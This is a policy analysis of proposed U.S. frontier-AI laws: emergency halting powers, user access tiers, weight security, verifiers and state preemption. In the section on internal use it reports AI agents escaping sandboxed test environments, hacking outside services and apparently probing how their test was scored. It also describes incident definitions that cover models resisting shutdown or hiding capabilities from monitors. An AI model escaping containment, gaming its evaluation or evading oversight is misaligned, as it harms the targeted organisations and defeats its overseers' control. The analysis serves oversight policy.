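Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. An action that breaks this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in Washington. *Congress moves at tech pace* speculates that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch, and expresses concern that the bill does not specify how Commerce would work with the FBI, the Pentagon and others during an attack.

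The clause depends on the government's reason, and Lutnick's letter gave a different one: the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia could obtain the models. A Commerce lawyer would argue that this is an ordinary export-control concern. Diversion can harm national security even if no one expects it to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill doesn't amend ECRA, the export-control statute. On its face, the June letter would therefore survive.

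Anthropic could reply that the stated reason wasn't the real one. The clause covers action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so it applies even if officials also had other motives. On the day of the letter, officials had told the company to fix a bypass or withdraw the models, and the next day David Sacks publicly gave the bypass as the reason. Courts sometimes question official explanations. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. But in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court accepted a national-security reason for a travel ban despite strong evidence of another motive. A judge reviewing an export letter would be more likely to follow *Trump v. Hawaii*.

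Even if the judge looked beyond the letter's wording to the officials' reasons for sending it, Anthropic would have to show that they believed its models presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be awkward, because Anthropic was telling its customers that the bypass was minor. If officials had only a smaller danger in mind, the clause wouldn't apply and the letter would stand.

The clause therefore requires more procedure for the graver danger. An official who fears that a model will kill a hundred people must determine that the risk exists, notify Congress and offer a hearing, while one who fears only that it will make foreign hackers somewhat more productive can skip those steps and send a letter that may take the product off the market just as completely. This gives the Commerce Department a reason to describe every danger as diversion. The sponsors' summary confirms that the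 clause's procedure is exclusive only for restrictions on "imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds".

Congress could make the clause depend on an order's effect instead of officials' reasons for issuing it. But a ban on every other federal restriction would go too far, because it could block sanctions on a Russian bank's account or a rule against sending weights to China. A workable version might cover any order that effectively withdraws a model from users in the United States, or from foreign users generally, and exempt restrictions on named foreign parties. That version would have prohibited the June letter. Congress could also amend ECRA to require any is-informed letter about a frontier model to meet section 8's rules on contents, time limits and hearings.

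The clause would do even less about informal pressure. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Nobody could enforce such a request, so making it "unenforceable" would change nothing.

### Other designs

Anthropic's draft bill uses almost the same numbers as section 8 but gives the decision to a judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. By including numbers, the draft fixes one of the weaknesses of the framework Anthropic published in June, which defined catastrophe without any. The draft also seems stricter on officials,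 since the framework would have let them temporarily restrict a model before a court ruled.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to halt a model. The Secretary would act through the cyber-defence agency CISA and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would have to build the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend individual accounts. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

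| | Who decides | Standard | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Hearing before the Secretary; no court, except on some constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of the same risk | 90 days, renewable | District court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
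| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Presumably as long as the judge orders | The judge rules before the halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | No end date | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

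Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after an incident, whereas the other two bills address future risks. An incident can be unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, but it can also be conduct that hurts nobody, such as interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding a capability from a monitor. The bill would let officials stop a deceptive model early, which section 8 might not, but it would give them no power over an obedient model that is about to help someone build a biological weapon. It wouldn't have covered the June bypass either, because no incident had occurred.

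Its definition of an incident also excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandboxed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and Lieu cited the hack as a reason for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). OpenAI could argue that an escape during a test falls within the exception. The better reading is that the exception doesn't cover what a model does after leaving the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't make that clear. The text is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

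Unlike section 8, the bill would let officials issue subpoenas and inspect a company to check that it had obeyed, require the order to be proportionate to the incident, and require the company to tell its users about the order as far as practicable. But the order would have no expiry date, and if the Secretary did not answer a company's petition within five days, the petition would count as refused. Aviation law has a similar timetable for the emergency suspension of a pilot's or airline's certificate, where the holder also has 48 hours to object and gets a ruling within five days. In aviation, though, the ruling comes from a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, rather than from the official who issued the order.

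Two proposals from November are at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Much of section 8's effect depends on exact wording, such as "on the ground that", so nobody can analyze the outline in the same way until its sponsors turn it into a bill. Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing models (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

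Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, has proposed a power to order corrections, which would address a gap in her own bill. The licensed assessors can recommend a fix, and the developer must reply within 14 days, but the bill penalizes only failure to cooperate or report, not refusal to make the fix. Commerce could perhaps make some fixes compulsory by regulation, but otherwise it would have few options between a recommendation and a halt. An official who can only order a halt may do nothing about a moderate fault, or exaggerate it to reach the catastrophic threshold. A power to order corrections would reduce both temptations, but it needs limits, because an order to correct a fault before release can delay a product as long as a ban.

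### An agency's order or a judge's

In October the news service Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, which covers Congress, that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The company wanted compulsory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce "an ongoing injunction power". The phrase is unclear. Courts normally issue injunctions, and Anthropic's own draft would have Commerce ask for one, so the company may have objected to Commerce issuing them itself. Or it may have objected to a power that lasts indefinitely. The report is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what the senators had drafted.

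Whatever the details of those talks, people disagree over who should decide. Supporters of an agency order argue partly that the executive branch can act quickly and has access to intelligence. They can add that officials know more about models than a judge does. A wrongful halt also does less harm than a wrongful refusal might, since it costs a company revenue and disrupts its customers for several weeks, while a judge who wrongly refuses a halt might allow a mass killing. King approves of letting Commerce step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. He thinks the department would seldom use the power because private assessors would do the daily supervision.

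Supporters of requiring a court order worry more about the Secretary's motives than about his delay. The Secretary answers to a president who may dislike the company, and the company may not dare to ask for a hearing if it needs the Secretary's goodwill to get its next product approved. A judge doesn't have that power over the company. Requiring a court order also means the government has to prove its case before the company is harmed.

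Courts can act faster than this debate suggests. Under the ordinary rules of federal procedure, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order the same day without hearing the other side. The applicant must provide a sworn statement of specific facts showing immediate and irreparable injury. The order normally expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it. If Anthropic's draft follows those rules, Commerce could have gone to court on the afternoon of 12 June. Someone would have had to swear to what the bypass could do, and that requirement alone might have led officials to test it first. But judges usually defer to the government on national security, particularly in the first hours, so going to court would probably have delayed a determined Secretary by only a day or so.

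The difference matters more in the following weeks. Someone outside the department would have had to decide around 26 June whether to renew a restraining order from 12 June. A provisional order under section 8 would still have had a month to run. The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which the Secretary can stop a model at once, but the order lapses after 10 or 14 days unless a judge extends it. Officials could still act quickly, and companies would get an independent decision while it still matters to them. Anthropic's June framework worked roughly like this, and was better designed than the company's later draft.

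Anthropic's position may still be changing. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of legislation that included independent safety testing and government authority to block models that fail it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such a wait would restrain companies without requiring an official to find that an emergency exists. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under the bill he has written with Senator Bernie Sanders, Congress itself would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

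### Prospects from January 2027

None of these bills is likely to pass in the few weeks before this Congress ends, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in January. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as still in committee.

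Wiblin expects Democrats to gain seats, giving them at least 250 in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Four Republican senators is plausible because several already want action on AI, but 11 would be difficult for any bill that costs companies much.

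The FRONTIER Act has advantages that most AI bills lack. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring, and it has won over some critics of the draft it came from. Bullock, who had called that draft "net-negative", described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King. But Trahan, one of its sponsors, may soon proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. That could make the bill stronger but lose it the votes it needs. In the Senate, Thune and Cruz will be in the minority, so the balance of power would be different if their talks resumed.

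Democrats have not settled what they want either. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill, whether federal law should displace state law, or even whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. They face public pressure to act. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but legislators can't use that result to choose between 45 days and 14, or between an agency and a judge.

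President Trump is the largest obstacle to these bills, and his likely objection differs by clause. The name of a kill-switch bill might bother him more than its contents, which would give his own officials a new power. The day before Lieu introduced his bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology. The exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act mentions the President and would take a power away from him. He has little reason to sign that, and Republicans who might vote for kill switches would have to vote to restrain a president of their own party.

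Sponsors could attach a halting power to a bill that the President needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto within nine days with many Republican votes. Wiblin thinks kill switches and compulsory incident reports may already have enough support in Congress to override a veto. If so, Congress could fairly soon pass a duty to build an off switch, and perhaps a power for officials to use it. The limits on that power are harder to pass, so supporters of a statute should be wary of accepting the switch first and leaving the hearing, the judge and the exclusivity clause for a later bill.

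## What standing rules on access and security would have to specify

Officials would seldom use a power to halt a model, but developers would routinely need to know which of their models the law covers, whom they may serve, how well they must guard the weights and who will check their compliance. Legislators have written much more about what developers must publish than about which customers they may serve. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Those measures don't settle who may use a model, which was the question in June.

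### Which developers and models to cover

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. The money figures are totals for the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
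| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Keep a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

A developer has to pass both the spending test and the revenue test to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on a frontier model but has nothing to sell would therefore stay in the lowest tier and would not have to disclose how it guards its weights. Safe Superintelligence was in a similar position in 2025, when it raised $2 billion without having a product. Anthropic's June framework avoids this problem by covering developers that pass either its revenue test or its spending test.

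The threshold of 10^26 operations may also be too high. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts only three models above it (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three is from Anthropic, although Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the model that alarmed the White House. Outsiders have to guess because developers rarely publish the figure, and newer models may well exceed the threshold. Officials might have to guess too, because the bill's registration statement has to list a developer's owners, addresses and contacts, but not how much computation it used.

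The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. California legislators considered but dropped a slower process, in which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and a new law would have been needed to cover them. A Michigan bill uses spending instead, and would cover a model that took over $5 million of computing to develop if the developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million.

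A capability test, such as the classified one in the June order, has different problems. Nobody can run it until the model exists, so a developer has to pay for training before learning which rules will apply. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a model that fails an exercise may pass it three months later with better software tools around it.

The two methods work best in sequence. The rules can first use a count of operations or a spending figure to determine who has to test, because developers know those numbers in advance. They can then use the test results to determine how strict the requirements are. A low testing threshold does little harm, since a developer whose model turns out to be harmless has only paid for some tests. The agency should be able to raise or lower the threshold, and to designate a model below it after hearing from the developer.

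### Tiers of users

The FRONTIER Act has no tiers of customers and no identity checks. A developer must publish any general restrictions on a model's use, but it chooses them. That is enough for most models. For one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in other people's software, a standing regime would probably need four levels of access:

- Anyone with an account can use the model with all its safeguards.
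- Professionals whose employer and purpose the developer has checked, such as a hospital's security team, can use it with particular safeguards switched off.
- Government testers and independent evaluators can use it without safeguards, on supervised systems.
- A few organisations, such as cloud companies, can hold the weights, under the same security rules as the developer.

The rules have to specify who admits applicants, on what evidence and how quickly, and whether rejected applicants get reasons and can appeal. When Lutnick exempted about a hundred institutions in June, he settled only the first of these points. Without criteria, places tend to go to organisations that officials already know. That puts the volunteers who maintain much of the software used by banks and hospitals at a disadvantage, because they have no government-relations staff.

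Reputation isn't a safe test for access either. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had planted it after more than two years of winning the maintainer's trust, and nobody has publicly established who he was. An access scheme for defenders would attract people like him, so it needs proof of identity at the start and monitoring afterwards.

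### Why a nationality rule fails without verification

A developer that sells remote access to its model usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows citizenship. A passport would, but export law exempts permanent residents and refugees, so the developer would also need immigration papers from many people with foreign passports. A business customer's account belongs to the employer, and the developer may never learn which employees use it. If the customer has built the model into its own app, the developer doesn't know who the app's users are.

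A provider that can't tell which users a rule excludes can either break the rule or exclude everybody. Commerce can fine an exporter for an unknowing violation, so a cautious company excludes everybody, as Anthropic did. The rule also shuts out a Canadian engineer at a bank but lets in a Russian operative with a stolen American account.

Banking law offers a more workable standard. Since 2003 American banks have had to collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and to check enough of this to form a reasonable belief that they know who the customer is. A bank that follows the procedure doesn't break this rule if an excellent forgery deceives it. An access law could give developers the same protection if they checked a user's identity, employer and sanctions status before switching off any safeguards. Requiring these checks for every user would be a mistake,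 because millions of people would have to hand over identity documents just to ask harmless questions, and the resulting database would be a target for hackers.

Foreign employees need a separate rule from foreign users, because employees can reach the model's weights and not just its answers. A rule based on the job would be easier to defend than one based on citizenship. It would give very few people access to the weights, require all of them to pass a background check, and prevent anyone from moving a large file alone. Theft by foreign employees is a real concern. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen working at Google, with stealing AI trade secrets by copying hundreds of files to a personal account. But limits on copying would have stopped a disloyal American just as well. Federal law also forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship, and in 2023 General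 Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-control checks had done so.

### Allies and open weights

Allied governments want to test a model before their citizens use it, and they want their banks and power companies to be among the defenders who get it early. The June draft of the Great American AI Act contained a section on coalitions with allied governments, but Bullock describes that section as covering research and technical standards. BIS, the export-control office, could do more without a new law. Its regulations already include an exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, that lets exporters send many controlled items to named friendly countries without individual licences. A similar exception for models could state which allied bodies qualify and how much notice they would get before losing access.

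Publishing a model's weights permanently gives everyone the highest level of access. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights can count as a "substantial modification". If it does, the developer has to publish a new report with its risk assessments, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The bill doesn't specify which version of the model the developer should assess. It should be the version with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, often at low cost. A rule could also require the developer to offer remote access for a few months first, so that defenders and testers can find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. This would delay open-weight releases without banning them.

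### How well to guard the weights

A large developer's framework under the FRONTIER Act must describe its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights". A sentence about following industry practice might satisfy that. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements by regulation, and those requirements would determine whether the duty has any substance.

In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop organised criminals and many insiders, and the fifth should stop the most capable states when they make the theft a priority. The researchers didn't think a company could reach the fifth level soon without government help.

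A regulation could use a model's test results to decide which of these security levels it must meet. A model that gives attackers little help could stay at the second level, while one like Mythos 5 might need the fourth. A single standard would either cost small developers too much or protect the most dangerous models too little. The higher levels slow research because engineers have to work on isolated machines with restricted copying. Developers could publish the level they have reached and share the details only with inspectors, who should test the defences by attacking them.

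The security duty also has to apply to every company that holds a copy of the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act places it on the company that trained the model, but cloud companies often hold copies of models they didn't train, and a thief can steal whichever copy is least protected.

### Models in use inside the company

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face in an attack that ran from the 11th to the 13th. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how their test was scored. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four other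 services.

No customer took part, so user tiers and identity checks would have made no difference. Nobody stole any weights. A review before public release would have come too late, because some of the agents were running on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

The FRONTIER Act also covers a company's internal use of its models. A large developer must set out in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and must send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The licensed verifiers must assess those risks too. The developer must also report "loss of control" of a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. OpenAI would have had until about 23 July to report, ten days after the attack ended and a week after the victim announced it. A company that monitors its agents poorly can lawfully report an incident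 late because it takes longer to learn of it.

California's SB 53 is narrower, counting a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A break-in like this one would have to qualify on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

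Reporting rules help officials learn from a breach but don't prevent one. For that, a standing regime would need rules on containment:

- Block outside connections from test environments by default, and check the block before each exercise.
- Record what every agent does, and give a named person the means to stop all of them at once.
- Hold outside contractors who run tests to the same rules.
- Tell the victim immediately. The FRONTIER Act requires reports to officials but none to the company that was attacked.

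The contractor rule matters because Anthropic's models got into three organisations' real systems from test environments that third parties ran. Meta had a similar incident after a wrong setting gave a model internet access. Preventing such errors is ordinary computer security and fairly cheap. But an agent that can discover unknown flaws may get through an ordinary barrier, so the most capable models may need machines with no physical connection to the internet. If a test needs internet access, a senior employee could approve it in writing. Any law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities also gives models more chances to escape, so the containment rules should take effect first.

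Officials will depend heavily on employees to learn what happens inside these companies. The FRONTIER Act has no section protecting whistleblowers. Bullock criticised the June draft for protecting only those who report a breach of federal law, because a lawful practice can also be dangerous. An engineer who noticed in June that a test environment was leaking might have had no violation to report. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan's rewrite will add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Customers never see this kind of internal use either.

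### Testing before release

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish its risk assessments before or when it releases a model, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model first. The licensed verifiers mainly judge the company's general precautions, and a new model can come out between their reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a substantial change to a model, but needs to know that the change is coming.

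A testing rule would need to specify a deadline for the developer to hand over the model, a minimum testing period, and what testers receive. Testers should get a version without safeguards, to learn what a thief could do with the model, and the version customers will use, to learn how easily it can be jailbroken. In June officials had a report about jailbreaking the customer version but no agreed way to relate it to what the model could do without safeguards. The rule should also say how much retesting an update requires. Otherwise developers will either repeat every test after trivial changes or avoid retesting by calling every change trivial.

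### Verifiers and their independence

Under the FRONTIER Act, a private body applies to the Under Secretary for a licence, submits its testing methods and shows that it is independent of the industry. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules, which is a good reason not to fix one test in a statute. But developers would choose their own verifiers, so competition could also reward leniency, as Bullock fears with Illinois's audits.

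The bill has several protections against this. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the fault and the developer ignored the warning. Congress's audit office would report every year on the verifiers' independence. But the bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of death or serious injury where there is clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier that was only careless would lose its licence after the disaster but owe the victims nothing. Fathom says verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the immunity leaves them only partly accountable. It would be safer for the agency to assign each verifier and pay it from a levy on developers.

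The timetable is slow. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first verifier got its licence at the end of that year, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. Government testers would have to do the verifiers' work until then.

### An agency with staff and money

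CAISI, Commerce's testing office, is the obvious candidate, but it now works by agreement and with limited funds. The FRONTIER Act omits the money that the June draft would have given CAISI. The bill has the Commerce Secretary appoint an Under Secretary but creates no office or staff for the post. The fees it allows pay only for the register of developers. Britain started its equivalent of CAISI in 2023 with £100 million.

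The top tier has about five companies, so the Under Secretary would receive at least ten verifiers' reports a year. A few dozen good people could read them. Repeating the tests is harder, because it takes large amounts of computing power and specialists whom the industry pays several times the top ordinary federal salary of about $200,000. Congress could allow higher salaries and let the agency charge developers for its work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges reactor owners.

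People disagree about whether this should be a new agency. In March the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. An Under Secretary inside Commerce would come close to meeting that demand. However, Commerce also promotes American exports and business, and Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. At the least, the people who test a model should publish or file their findings before the Secretary decides what to do, so that nobody can change the findings to suit the decision.

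### Permission first, or duties with a power to intervene

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model unless somebody stops it. Two proposals from the left would reverse this. The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would require advanced systems to get approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before deployment, once the bill's pause ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that did so.

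Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a framework that does not yet have bill text. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

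Prior approval has an advantage when mistakes are irreversible, because the developer has to produce the evidence before anyone is at risk. Both proposals might also have helped with the July break-in, one by pausing the work and the other by moving the tests to government premises, but a licence covering only public release would not have.

The Sanders–Casar bill and Jayapal's framework both have trouble with definitions. A summary of the bill, as MeriTalk reports it, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that definition. Jayapal's framework doesn't define an AI company. The role it gives Congress also repeats a mistake made by state legislatures, which once chartered corporations one by one. Most gave up the practice during the nineteenth century, largely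 because it bred favouritism and bribery. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, makes a similar point about a cabinet department that could decide which systems may proceed. The column also questions Washington's competence, citing losses at the Postal Service, but concedes that this doesn't prove an AI regulator would fail.

The main practical difference between a licence and the FRONTIER Act is what happens when officials do nothing. An overworked or hostile agency can block a model under a licence by not answering, while an overworked agency lets everything through under the Act. Merger law has a useful compromise. Since the late 1970s, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more information, but they must go to court to block the deal. Congress could apply the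 same rule to models that cross a capability threshold, and require a similar notice before a developer gives such a model to large numbers of internal agents. Under that rule, officials would have had to raise their doubts about Fable 5 before its release or explain later what had changed.

### State laws and the European model

Several state legislatures have already written some of these rules. California's law is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. CSIS finds that the three measures agree on safety frameworks and risk assessment but differ on outside checks and deadlines.

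| Text | Outside check | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory audit | 15 days, or 24 hours in the same case |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Expected under the Code, unless the model resembles a safe one or no suitable expert is available | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
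| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory for the two higher tiers | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police in the same case |

Penalties differ far more. Zweifel-Keegan says the state laws cap them at $1 million to $3 million. Anthropic was reportedly earning $65 billion a year this summer, so $3 million is about 24 minutes of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches of its ordinary duties, and the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

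Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for a product used in every state. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bullock adds that federal agencies can write detailed technical rules far better than a state can, and that only Washington can handle national security. The case for a single set of rules is clearly right on access, since it would make no sense for fifty states to keep separate lists of trusted users.

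Opponents answer that states have acted while Congress hasn't. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to block state laws through the defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The existing state laws still differ little, though the differences could grow as states respond to this summer's incidents.

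Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is much narrower than that ban. On catastrophic risk, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Read literally, the clause would still let a state require stronger security for model weights, because weight security is not one of the three areas. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties.

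The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would bind the states on the day the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If "new" obligations include those in existing state laws, as the sponsors evidently intend, California would lose its power to enforce published safety plans a year before a federal duty replaced it. Congress could fix this by starting preemption only when the matching federal rule takes effect.

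Trahan's reported rewrite would override only weaker state laws. That protects the public better, but it gives companies little of the uniformity they want, since the strictest state would still set the standard. A fairer compromise would set a single federal format and deadline for reports, which would not reduce safety, and let states require stronger precautions until the federal government has a working agency.

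### What the executive could set alone

The President can't create general duties for developers, but he can do more than publish advice. The government buys AI models, and its contracts can require security levels and containment rules. He could also revive President Biden's reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act. The next administration could end any of these measures.

| Part of the regime | The executive could set alone | Needs Congress |
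|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Published thresholds for voluntary reviews and export rules | A threshold that creates duties for every developer |
| Access for Americans | Tiers that developers agree to | Binding tiers, with reasons and an appeal |
| Access for foreigners | Licence terms, an identity-check standard and exceptions for allies, as far as export law reaches | Clear authority over remote use |
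| Foreign employees | Licence terms for controlled technology; vetting under government contracts | Vetting by role at every covered developer |
| Open-weight release | Voluntary tests beforehand | A required assessment or waiting period |
| Weight security | A graded standard, binding on government suppliers | The same standard for every holder of the weights |
| Testing before release | Reviews by agreement | A duty to hand over the model, and a fixed period for testing |
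| Internal use | Containment rules in contracts; some compulsory reports | Containment and incident duties for all; protection for whistleblowers |
| Outside verifiers | A voluntary accreditation scheme | Compulsory verification, licences and any immunity |
| Agency | Reorganising CAISI within its present budget | New money, higher pay, fees and powers of inspection |
| Prior approval | Nothing for domestic releases | Any licence, charter or compulsory wait |
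| State laws | Lawsuits against particular state laws | General preemption, or power for an agency to preempt |
| Emergency and corrective orders | Export letters, within the limits of that law | A power that also covers domestic and internal use |
| Reports on export-control actions | Publishing criteria and reasons | A deadline that ends the restriction if officials miss it |
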